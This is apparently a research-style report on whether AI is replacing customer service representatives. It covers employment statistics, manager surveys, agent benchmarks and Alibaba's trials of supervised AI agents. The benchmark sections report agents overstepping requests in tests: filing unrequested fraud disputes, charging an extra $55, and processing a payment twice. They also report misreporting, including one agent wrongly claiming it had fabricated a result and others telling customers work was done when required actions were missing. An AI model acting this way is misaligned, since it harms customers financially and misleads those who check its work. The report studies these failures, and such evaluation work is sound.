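| Employer survey, Daily Herald | Representatives who are employees | About 2.6 million in May 2025 | −4.8% in a year |
| Household survey, FRED | Representatives who are full-time employees | 2,157,000 in 2023; 1,936,000 in 2024; 1,928,000 in 2025 | −10.2%, then −0.4% |
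| Business support services, FRED | All employees in the industry | 639,800 in December 2025 | −3.0% in 2022; −6.4% in 2023; −6.7% in 2024 |

All four series fall, but at different times. In the employer survey, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025, while total US employment rose by 0.8%, so a weak economy doesn't explain the loss. In the household survey, nearly all of the decline came a year earlier.

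That survey also suggests that much of the fall could be a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic, rather than an effect of AI. The number of full-time representatives rose by 19% between 2020 and 2023, to the highest level since the series began in 2000. In 2025 it was only 2.5% lower than in 2019.

In the industry figures, employment in business support services was already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Language models can't have caused that decline, and offshoring is a likely reason. Employment fell about twice as fast in 2023 and 2024, when AI may have contributed, but the decline then seems to have slowed. The industry lost only about 0.5% of its jobs between August and December 2025.

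Employers could have made cuts of this size without dismissing anyone. The BLS expects 341,700 representatives' jobs to open each year as people retire or move to other occupations, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025). The fall of 148,000 in the BLS total equals 43% of those openings. Many more people leave one contact centre for another. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) puts annual turnover at American centres at 30% to 45%, which would mean roughly 840,000 to 1.27 million departures a year. Employers could have made the same cuts by leaving 12% to 18% of those positions empty.

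If companies shrink in this way, the people most affected should be those looking for a first job. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of US payroll data through June. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed ones. Weaker hiring explained most of the gap, according to The Straits Times. The researchers call their results descriptive, so they don't claim that AI caused the gap. Customer support shows the same split between younger and older workers as software development does, according to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, which cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report.

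Payroll records are good evidence for this comparison because they show whom employers pay. ADP, a payroll company that works with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, has records for about 26 million US workers, roughly a fifth of the private-sector workforce, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*.

A large effect on young workers can be hard to see in total employment figures. If one representative in eight is aged 22 to 25, a 19% shortfall in that group lowers the total number of representatives by only 2.4%. This helps reconcile the Stanford findings with a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and employment across the US economy.

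### What managers report

Gartner, a business research firm, has asked customer service leaders directly whether they reduced staffing because of AI. In October 2025, 20% of the 321 leaders surveyed said they had (Gartner, *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction*, 2025). In July and August 2026, 21% of the 275 leaders surveyed said the same (Gibson, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, 2026).

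AI developers released much better models between the two surveys. If companies adopted capable AI as readily as Dwarkesh Patel expects, and these models were good enough to replace representatives, the share of companies that had cut staff should have risen noticeably. The lack of a noticeable rise is some evidence that organisations are slow to react, or that the models still lacked something important. But the samples were so small that the surveys could easily have missed an increase of several percentage points. They also don't show whether the companies that had already cut staff went on to cut more.

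The 21% of organisations that had cut staff because of AI did so by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size, total employment would have fallen by about 3.5% (21% of 16.7%), or about 2.3% a year. This is close to the average decline in Revelio's worldwide count, but the match may be a coincidence, because Gartner's figure covers only cuts that managers attribute to AI, while Revelio's includes every gain and loss.

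The estimate also depends on the size of the companies that made the cuts. The implied loss would be 5.8% if they were on average twice as large as the others, and 2.0% if they were half as large.

Managers may also be failing to report much of AI's effect on staffing. In the autumn 2025 survey, 63% of leaders said they were gradually reducing frontline headcount through attrition, according to Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026). Yet only 20% in the same survey said they had reduced staffing because of AI. Some may have been shrinking for other reasons or may have only just begun, and others may not count an unfilled vacancy as a staff cut.

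In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, while 20% used forced reductions. At an annual turnover of 30%, a complete freeze shrinks a centre by about 15% in six months. If every centre with a freeze had maintained a complete one for six months, total employment would have fallen by almost 7%, about twice the 3.5% implied by the reported cuts. Most freezes were therefore probably partial or short, or managers didn't attribute the resulting losses to AI.

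Some substitution doesn't reduce headcount. In October 2025, 55% of leaders said their staffing was stable while they handled more customers. If their contacts had increased by 10%, they would have needed about 10% more representatives at the old level of productivity, equal to 5.5% of the workforce across all the organisations. That would be more than the reported cuts, though better self-service menus or busier representatives could account for some of the avoided hiring.

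Gartner emphasises that companies are changing jobs more than eliminating them. In the 2026 survey, 71% of leaders were moving representatives into other roles within customer service, and 39% were moving them to other parts of the business. More than half had hired specialists to support AI. These changes may protect current staff, but if a company doesn't fill a transferred representative's old position, beginners have one fewer opening.

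Gartner found that 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier cuts and 11% planned to within 18 months. It considers this early support for its prediction that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Even if all the rehiring followed AI cuts, only a third of the companies that made such cuts would have rehired anyone so far. Rehiring of any size counts, so a company that dismissed 100 people and took back five would be included.

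### How the predictions fared

Gartner and Altman overestimated how quickly AI would reduce the need for customer service representatives, while the BLS expected their employment to decline slowly and now reports a fast decline.

Gartner forecast in 2022 that conversational AI would cut contact centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026, as Ravindran and colleagues note. At the US median wage for customer service representatives, $44,770 a year, that sum would pay about 1.8 million representatives, equal to two-thirds of the number employed in the US.

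Worldwide, the fall since December 2023 comes to about 860,000 jobs if Cavell's estimate of the workforce is about right. Even if AI had caused all of those losses, each lost job would have to save $93,000 a year to reach Gartner's figure. At a more plausible average cost of $25,000 per worker across rich and poor countries, the saving would be about $21 billion. Savings from avoided hiring could add a good deal, but the forecast still looks several times too high.

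Gartner has since predicted that AI agents will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. It is too early to judge that forecast. Even if it comes true, the remaining contacts could take up most of representatives' time.

In July 2025, Sam Altman said that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone". He gave no date, so the prediction could still come true, but it was plainly wrong as a guide to the following year. By May 2026, HCAMag reports, Altman was telling audiences in Asia that AI had replaced workers more slowly and less fully than he had expected, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". That may be a reasonable view of employment in general, but it may concede too much about American customer service, where employment was already falling.

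The BLS made the opposite mistake and predicted too slow a decline. It projected that the number of customer service representatives in the US would fall by 5.5% between 2024 and 2034, to 2,660,300. The number was already down to 2,666,000 in 2025. About 96% of the projected ten-year decline seems to have happened in one year, although changes in how the agency estimated the starting total could account for some of it.

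CMP Research, which studies the contact centre industry, says employment fell to 2,595,750 workers in 2025, below the 2,673,300 projected for 2034. It puts the loss at more than 218,000 jobs in a year. Lewis reports CMP's claim in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, on the blog of a company that sells voice AI.

These numbers appear to mix two official series. CMP's projection for 2034 is exactly 5% below the BLS total for 2024, so someone probably applied a rounded percentage instead of using the published figure. The 2025 number fits the employer survey, which leaves out self-employed people. Subtracting it from the 2024 total, which includes them, gives a loss of 218,000, but the loss within the broader series was 148,000. CMP is right that the decline came far ahead of schedule, but the comparable total for 2025 had not quite fallen to the level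 projected for 2034.

The projection failed partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace. The agency acknowledges in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. It now projects another 5.3% decline, to 2,524,100 representatives in 2035, which is almost the same slow rate from a lower starting point. The consultancy WDGC, writing in Contact Center Pipeline, thinks the decline over ten years might be closer to 10%, which one more year like 2025 would be enough to reach.

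### Data that would isolate AI's effect

To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to follow the same kinds of customer contacts before and after a company gives them to an AI agent. National employment totals can't provide this comparison, and neither can surveys that ask managers afterward why staffing changed.

Suppose the phone company's provider has ten similar clients. It randomly picks five to get an AI agent in January, and the other five get it in July. For each client, it records how many contacts arrive, how difficult they are, how many the AI agent resolves without the customer coming back, and how many hours representatives work. From January to June, the second group shows what would probably have happened to the first without the AI agent. If representatives' hours fall by 12% in the first group and 2% in the second over those months, the AI agent caused about 10 percentage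 points of the first group's fall.

The provider would also have to record hires, transfers, resignations and dismissals separately, so that a halt in recruiting shows up. It would need to track each client's work across borders too. If the phone company closed a centre in Ohio and moved the work to Manila, the move would look like automation in the American figures alone and like growing demand in the Philippine ones.

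Large providers such as Concentrix probably have most of this information already. But clients may not want outsiders to see it, and a provider that sells AI has little reason to publish disappointing results. Even good records from one provider would miss effects on its competitors. Lower costs might help it win their clients, so its own employment could rise while the industry's fell. Researchers would need to combine several providers' records with national figures.

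Measures of an occupation's exposure to AI don't show whether its employment will rise or fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has begun to rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do or assist with, and by how people already use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the highest category, but the BLS projects that employment will fall by 5% among representatives and grow by nearly 4% among web developers. The categories don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one, and the BLS describes the effect on employment as highly uncertain.

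The Philippine industry could make its figures much more useful by counting representatives separately from accountants and other staff, and by publishing the number and ages of new hires. Gartner could improve its survey by also asking managers how many vacancies they left unfilled because AI was doing the work.

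## Whether AI agents can resolve support requests reliably

In tests with simulated customers, the best AI agents now resolve nearly all requests of some kinds but only about half of others. They do best in text with a short rulebook, and worse on the phone or when they have to search hundreds of company documents for the answer. Dwarkesh Patel's view that the models still lack something therefore has good support for harder requests but little for the easiest ones. AI agents also tend to fail at the same requests each time, so a second attempt seldom helps.

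### How the tests work

Most of these tests have four parts: a simulated customer, a company rulebook, tools that change a database, and a check of the final records. In a test based on the roaming dispute, a language model would play the customer, and it might be privately instructed to demand the whole $40 back and refuse a partial credit. The AI agent would get a rulebook with the first-line representative's $25 limit and would have to pass larger claims to a specialist. Its tools would be small programs that look up the account, grant a credit or open a case in a database that stands in for the phone company's records. When the conversation ends, a program would compare the database with the correct result. Here that is an open case and no credit, so an AI agent that apologised politely and credited the full $40 would fail.

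τ-bench (tau-bench) established this design in June 2024 with retail and airline requests. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. In the original paper, Shunyu Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It succeeded in all of eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

Hard requests are often hard because the AI agent has to keep track of conditions and changes. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes customers who want an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise, or who change their minds after the agent has proposed something. Sometimes an early change to an order makes a later one impossible. Chen and colleagues built a system that detects such requests and adds a second check before each change to the records. It improved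 results on the difficult retail requests in all three set-ups they tried, but results across all tasks were mixed.

τ²-bench, which Victor Barres and colleagues released in June 2025, adds technical support for phones, where the customer has to act too. An AI agent can't turn off flight mode on the customer's phone, for example, so it has to explain how and check whether it worked. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues note in *DUPLEXWORLD* (2026) that success rates were 18 to 25 percentage points lower when the AI agent had to guide the customer than when it did everything itself. Newer models have almost eliminated the problem. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

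Airline requests remain harder. Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline* reports a score of 79.9% for Claude Fable 5, a more recent model. Flaws in the test may explain some of the missing 20 points, because small ambiguities in a rulebook can decide whether an AI agent passes. Sierra corrected some of the older tasks when it released τ³-bench in March 2026.

### Long rulebooks and phone calls

A company's rules may fill hundreds of documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* simulates a bank's support desk with 698 documents, on topics from savings rates to card replacement. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten uses of a tool. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max. Scores are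 rising quickly, but the best AI agent still fails almost half of the tasks.

Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the AI agents the relevant documents, the best score at launch was still about 40%. Many agents did what the customer needed and then took an action nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

Speech causes further failures. *τ-Voice* (2026), by Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, turned 278 of the existing text tasks into phone calls. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Voice systems completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. If the software mishears a customer's name, for example, it may be unable to confirm who is calling and therefore unable to do anything else.

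Voice systems have improved quickly since then. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of the gain came in about two months, with an xAI system that can reason during the call.

Bhosale and colleagues tested the same xAI system on calls from customers who had already tried self-service without success. These calls are closer to the ones that reach a representative. The system wasn't allowed to transfer them. It completed 49% of the tasks, the most of the five systems tested, although that average also includes giving directions to a pedestrian, which isn't customer service. One system's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% across subjects such as banking and insurance, so a provider can't assume that an AI agent that works for one client will work for the next.

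### Saying the right thing and doing it

The most detailed recent test is *CRM-Agent-Bench* by Banerjee, Lan and Cao (December 2026). Companies keep their customer records in customer relationship management (CRM) software. The three researchers work for Salesforce, which sells both CRM software and AI agents. They tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in nine business domains.

Each task has its own list of checks, and the AI agent has to pass all of them. The checks can cover the actions it took or had to avoid, the details it entered, the order of the steps, what it told the customer and the final records. In one task, a customer asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180. After hearing that there isn't enough money, the customer says the amount should have been $50. The agent has to check both amounts, never attempt the $1,000 transfer, and leave $130 in the account. Gemini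 3.1 Pro did this correctly.

The sixteen systems had overall success rates from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in first place. The top eight were within three points of one another. Customer support was the hardest domain and the largest, with 125 tasks. The systems averaged 56.35% there, over 20 points less than in travel, the next hardest. Muse Glimmer 30B, a small model that came twelfth overall, had the best customer support score, at 68%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.2%.

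In one support task, which resembles the roaming dispute, a customer has an urgent billing problem that the company's help articles don't solve. The AI agent has to identify the customer, classify the problem, search the articles, open a case and tell the customer which team will handle it.

AI agents sometimes told customers the right thing without doing everything the task required. In 402 of the tasks, a language model also judged whether the AI agent had told the customer what it should. Across the sixteen systems, 5,592 conversations passed this check, but 650 of them, about one in nine, failed another check. In 508 of the 650, the AI agent had left out a required action or hadn't repeated it enough times. A manager who only read the transcripts would probably have counted most of these conversations as resolved.

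An AI agent can also do too much. In one payments task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a simulated customer's $15.50 PayPal payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction. It did all four and correctly told the customer that the purchase had earned 155 points. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools hadn't supplied. The agent responded by wrongly claiming that it had made up the earlier result, and it later ran the whole checkout again.

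This conversation passed every check except the one on the records. The AI agent took all the required actions in the right order and with the right details, and it told the customer the right number of points. But it processed the purchase twice, so the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

CRM-Agent-Bench could miss a similar mistake elsewhere, because only 200 of its 555 tasks include a check of the records. Banerjee and colleagues also had a person review 16 cases, chosen to test the grading, without seeing the program's verdicts. The reviewer rejected two that the program had accepted. In one, the customer had asked only for a receipt, but the AI agent charged another $55.

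The systems broke explicit prohibitions less often than they left work unfinished. On the 165 tasks that included a prohibition, they respected it in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. The violations include actions that the company's software blocked, such as trying to cancel another customer's appointment. Good access controls can therefore prevent some of the harm from violations, but they don't solve the more common problem of unfinished work.

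### Succeeding every time

A contact centre handles the same kinds of request thousands of times, so it matters whether an AI agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an AI agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If an AI agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

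where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Researchers then average it over all the tasks.

Suppose an AI agent succeeds in four of five attempts at the roaming dispute. Of the ten possible sets of three attempts, four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% would give 51%, but with so few attempts that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

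Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues give the wrong definition for pass^k. A programmer who can run ten attempts and keep the best one may care more about pass@k, but a customer usually gets one attempt, and the AI agent may already have moved money by the end of it.

Banerjee and colleagues ran their full test three times, so pass^3 is the share of tasks that a system completed in all three rounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.53% of tasks per round. If all tasks were equally hard and its errors were independent, it would have completed 0.8553³, or 62.6%, in all three rounds. If it had failed exactly the same tasks each time, it would have completed 85.5%. It actually completed 78.2% (434 tasks), about two-thirds of the way from 62.6% to 85.5%.

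Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 75 tasks in the second round and 75 in the third, and 60 tasks failed in both. A second attempt therefore fixed only one failure in five. If the errors had been independent, it would have fixed more than four in five.

Retrying with a different model might work better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed 104 tasks in the first round, but they failed only 50 of the same tasks. The company would still have to know which contacts had gone wrong. It would also have to undo any changes from the first attempt before retrying, or the customer could pay twice.

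If an AI agent always gets the same requests wrong, a company that can recognise those requests can send them straight to representatives and let the AI agent handle the rest. Recognising them is harder in practice than in a benchmark, where the same task is repeated word for word. A customer with a roaming dispute, for example, may begin by saying only that the bill looks high.

It would help if AI agents could predict when they were likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 15 models released over 24 months, along with their consistency and how well they handled rephrased requests and faulty tools. Accuracy improved much faster than reliability. Narayanan, a co-author, had already listed this gap among the causes of slow adoption.

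However, one of their measures can fall even when an AI agent improves. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, and if it improves until it succeeds half of the time, its score drops to 0. The results from the simulated bank are more encouraging, although the agents are still far from dependable. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the share of tasks completed at the first attempt rose by less than half, from 25.5% to 37.4%, but the share completed four times out of four (pass^4) more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%.

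### Handling complaints

Complaints require judgement as well as correct records. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 scenarios from complaints that people posted on X about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. A simulated customer first tells only part of the story and reveals more depending on how the AI agent responds. A language model then rates the conversation from 1 to 5 on how the AI agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how fair the outcome was.

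The two best models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5, averaged between 3.4 and 3.8 in each industry. All seven models scored higher on the outcome than on the process or the treatment of the customer. Ng and colleagues found that AI agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had given less than a fifth of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to wait longer, but still made an offer within its first two replies in 79% of conversations.

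In the roaming dispute, such an AI agent might offer a $25 credit before asking where the customer had been. The customer might accept, but nobody would discover the mast across the border, so the same charge could appear on the next bill.

The models could tell serious complaints from minor ones, and most offered more for the serious ones. They were bad at asking questions before proposing a solution, and handled complaints better when Ng and colleagues gave them the whole story at the start. Written procedures also helped, raising GPT-5's average from 3.45 to 3.92.

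Training made an even larger difference. Ng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on selected examples of good complaint handling and on pairs of better and worse replies. Its average score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, slightly above GPT-5's 3.44 on the same scenarios, while the average compensation it offered fell by almost half. This is some evidence against Patel's doubt that training models for particular situations is worthwhile, since one round of training helped with complaints in general. But the trained model still learned nothing from one customer that it could use with the next.

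The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether human representatives are more patient than AI agents. They may also offer a quick credit to end an unpleasant call. The AI agents had no access to company systems, and most of the models were old by the time the study appeared in October 2026.

### How far to trust the scores

Simulated customers are the most obvious weakness of all these tests. To check how much the choice of simulator matters, Banerjee and colleagues had two models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, play the customers for six of the systems. Average success changed by at most two points. Between 7% and 14% of individual verdicts changed, compared with 5% to 10% when they repeated the test with the same simulator. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of simulator. But both simulators were language models, so the comparison can't show how the AI agents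 would do with people who ramble, leave out the account number or hang up.

Simulated customers can also cause failures that real ones wouldn't. In a trial with Grok 4.6, the customer wanted to know the status of an order. The AI agent asked for a PIN, which the task didn't require, and the simulated customer invented one. The AI agent tried it 18 times. It also looked up the order and found that the parcel had arrived, but it never told the customer.

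The scores also don't measure what share of a company's contacts AI could resolve. Researchers choose tasks to cover a range of difficulties, whereas a real contact centre may get hundreds of simple questions for every complicated dispute. An AI agent that completes 56% of the support tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench might resolve much more than 56% of an ordinary day's contacts, or less than 56% if customers already resolve the easy ones through self-service. Results with real customers are better evidence of the share AI could resolve.

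None of these tests includes a comparable score for people. Representatives make mistakes too, as the repeat contacts on Taobao suggest. The best AI agent is close to experienced representatives if they would complete 70% of the support tasks under the same strict checks, but far behind them if they would complete 95%.

The scores in CRM-Agent-Bench probably understate what the best current models can do. None of the sixteen systems tested came from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families, even though a GPT-6 model played some of the customers. Banerjee and colleagues also ran the systems at low reasoning effort, which limits how much reasoning a model does before it acts. A stronger model allowed to reason for longer might do considerably better on the support tasks.

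Salesforce and Sierra both sell AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in how these tests turn out. They benefit if AI agents look good enough to buy, but also if general-purpose models look unreliable without a specialist company's help. Both companies have published them, so outsiders can inspect the tasks and rerun the tests.

### A score that would settle the question

The best test would use a random sample of one client's real contacts, including phone calls. Experienced representatives and an AI agent would handle the same sample with the same rulebook, access and authority, and a program would then check the records. A handover would count as correct where the rulebook requires one. If the AI agent did at least as well as the representatives, made no more harmful changes to the records and was as consistent over repeated attempts, a lack of capability would no longer be the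 obstacle for that client.

Until someone publishes such a comparison, a reasonable substitute would be a score of 95% on the customer support tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench, with a pass^3 of at least 90%, and similar results on the simulated bank and the phone calls. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but current scores are well below any plausible one. The best are 68% on the support tasks, 51.3% on the simulated bank and 67% on the phone calls in τ-Voice.

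AI agents have already passed that threshold in written technical support with a short rulebook. An agent that averages 99.3% on those tasks must have a pass^3 (the share of tasks it completes in all three attempts) of at least 97.9%, because a 0.7% failure rate over three attempts can affect at most 2.1% of tasks. If a company's simplest written contacts resemble these tasks and it still pays people to answer them, the likelier reasons are that real customers behave differently from simulated ones or that there are obstacles outside the model.

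## Quality control when AI answers real customers

Real customers lose patience and change the subject, so an AI agent that passes a simulated test can still disappoint them. In a randomised trial at Alibaba in August 2024, an AI agent finished about a third of its chats without help. People had to take over the rest, which offset part of the labour the software saved. Customers didn't come back noticeably more often, but they gave much lower ratings. A company that cuts staff before it knows how much help its software needs may have to reverse the cuts, although Salesforce seems to have sustained large cuts.

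### Faster work with AI assistants

The 15% productivity gain that Punongbayan cites comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a field study of 5,172 representatives who provided chat support for a large seller of business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare representatives who had it with those still waiting. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest replies that representatives could edit or ignore. Representatives with the assistant achieved the 15% gain by finishing chats faster, handling more of them at once and resolving a slightly larger share.

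Less skilled and less experienced representatives gained most, resolving 30% more issues per hour. Representatives with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best representatives became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. When the software temporarily broke down, people who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, so they had probably learned from its suggestions. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new representatives quit. Lower turnover saves money on training, but it also slows how quickly a centre could shrink by not replacing people who leave.

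*Generative AI in Action* reports much smaller gains from a randomised trial at Alibaba in January and February 2024. Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 first-year representatives an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds, and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, and the assistant didn't change that share. Representatives used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats, which explains some of the difference from the American results. But even in those chats, the estimated time saving was only about 4%.

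The assistant sped up a small part of the work. Representatives took about 36 seconds to identify the problem, in chats that lasted almost eight minutes. They might then have to contact the seller or consult another system before approving a solution, and suggested text does little to shorten that wait. An assistant with access to the company's systems may save much more time. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers at the cosmetics company now spend 64% less time on a case. To issue a discount code, they used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes, and now they type a request. A company's success story is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but this example suggests why connecting the assistant to the company's systems matters.

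These assistants only help with contacts that reach a person, so they reduce the labour per contact without removing the worker. If all the work in a centre of 100 advisers took 64% less time, 36 advisers could do it, but going below 36 would require software that completes contacts without an adviser. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond make no claim about total employment, but they note that a company might respond by hiring more beginners, who become productive sooner with an assistant, or by developing AI that replaces them.

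An AI assistant can also make good representatives worse. At Alibaba, the fifth of representatives with the best earlier ratings received lower ratings after they got the assistant, and more of their customers contacted customer service again. They handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. A company that looks only at average results would miss this decline.

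### Alibaba's trial of an AI agent

Seven months later, Alibaba tested software that talked to customers itself. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, with the first two weeks of the month as a baseline. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise the AI agent, while the other 345 kept answering all their chats themselves. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats and compared how much each group's results changed after 15 August. This method removes the effects of differences that existed before the trial and of events, such as a busy shopping week, that affected both groups.

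The AI agent could attempt only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. Workers with access to it supervised those chats and answered the rest as before. Together, the agent and its supervisors handled the eligible chats about 15% faster than people working alone. However, customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, a large drop given an average rating of about 3.6. Only 17% of all chats received a rating.

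The effect on repeat contacts is less certain. The share of eligible chats that led to another contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, as the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The trial therefore rules out a collapse in the number of problems resolved, but a modest decline is quite possible.

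Workers who supervised the AI agent did slightly better in their other chats. Ratings rose by 0.09 points and the chats became 1.8% shorter, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. The average rating across all chats didn't fall, because this small improvement applied to 94% of chats and the large decline to 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would begin to fall once the AI agent handled about 18% of chats. But the threshold could be higher, because the benefit to other chats might well grow as workers hand over more of their load.

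The trial showed little saving in labour. The AI agent finished about 35% of the eligible chats without a worker taking over, or about 2% of all chats. Alibaba also paid workers the same amount for an eligible chat whether they answered it or only supervised it. To save money, a company would have to pay less for supervision or give each supervisor many more chats.

### Takeovers by people

Wang and colleagues divided the AI agent's chats into four groups and compared each group with similar chats that people had handled from the start. They matched chats on features such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance. They estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and reported the coefficients as percentages, which is inaccurate for large effects. For example, they report a coefficient of −0.646 as a 64.6% reduction, but it means a reduction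 of about 48% (1 − e^−0.646). The table gives the differences between the groups and their matched chats, using converted figures for durations.

| What happened in the chat | Share of AI agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts, in percentage points | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 (could be chance) | −0.86 |
| Software detected a request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
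| Worker stepped in before any alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |

When a person took over because the software recognised that the AI agent couldn't handle a request, the chat took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start. Takeovers went much worse after the software had detected frustration. These chats took 50% longer than similar ones, customers came back more often, and ratings fell by almost a full point.

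Frustrated customers account for only a small part of the overall fall in ratings, because there were few of them. Roughly two-thirds of the fall comes from chats the AI agent finished alone. Since these customers didn't come back more often, Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the AI agent communicated. That would be easier to fix than an inability to solve problems, but it also means that human takeovers can't prevent low ratings if nobody notices a problem.

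The comparison between the four groups is less reliable than the trial's main results. Wang and colleagues could match the AI agent's chats with human chats that began in a similar way, but they couldn't tell which customers in the human chats would have become frustrated with an AI agent. So they compared a group selected for frustration with a group that included many calm people. Some of the frustrated customers would probably have given a human agent a low rating too. The same problem makes the AI agent look better in the chats it finished alone, since nothing had gone visibly wrong in them, yet customers still gave those chats low ratings.

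### Who watches the AI agent and why late help fails

The worker responsible for each of the AI agent's chats also served other customers, typically about three chats at a time, so Alibaba's software did much of the monitoring. One program checked the customer's language for signs of frustration or doubt about who was answering. The other checked whether the customer's request had changed or moved outside the topics the AI agent could handle.

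An example in the study shows how a takeover can help. A customer had paid 653 yuan but was refunded only 598. The AI agent followed the standard procedure, confirmed that the refund had gone through and told the customer that there was no problem. This was true of the refund on record but didn't address the missing money, and the customer kept asking where it was. A worker took over, checked the order, found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the refund request, and refunded the difference.

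Technical alerts, which concerned the content of a request, tended to come early, while the customer was still fairly calm. Alerts about frustration came later, after several unhelpful exchanges. Human workers handled 43% of the exchanges in chats with frustration alerts, compared with 65% in chats with technical alerts. The share was lower mainly because the AI agent had continued for longer before they took over. The workers themselves averaged 5.1 exchanges with the customer after frustration alerts, only slightly fewer than the 5.5 after technical alerts.

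Workers made somewhat less effort with frustrated customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 10.0 messages and 58% after technical alerts. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think workers held back because they saw these conversations as hard to save.

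The pay scheme may be another reason. Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a quality bonus for chats that only people could handle. It paid for chats eligible for AI by volume alone, so workers gained little by spending longer on an angry customer. This would also give them a reason to shift their attention to their other chats, where ratings improved. Companies that want workers to rescue failed conversations may have to pay them to do so.

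Alerting workers earlier could help, and the trial gives this some support. Workers who stepped in without being prompted did so earlier, and their customers came back slightly less often than those in similar human chats. But earlier alerts also produce more false alarms. If the phone company's software alerted a representative whenever a customer with a roaming charge sounded annoyed, representatives would take over many chats that the AI agent could have finished. People already handled 65% of the AI agent's chats at some point in the trial, and making supervision safer in this way would further reduce the labour that the agent saves.

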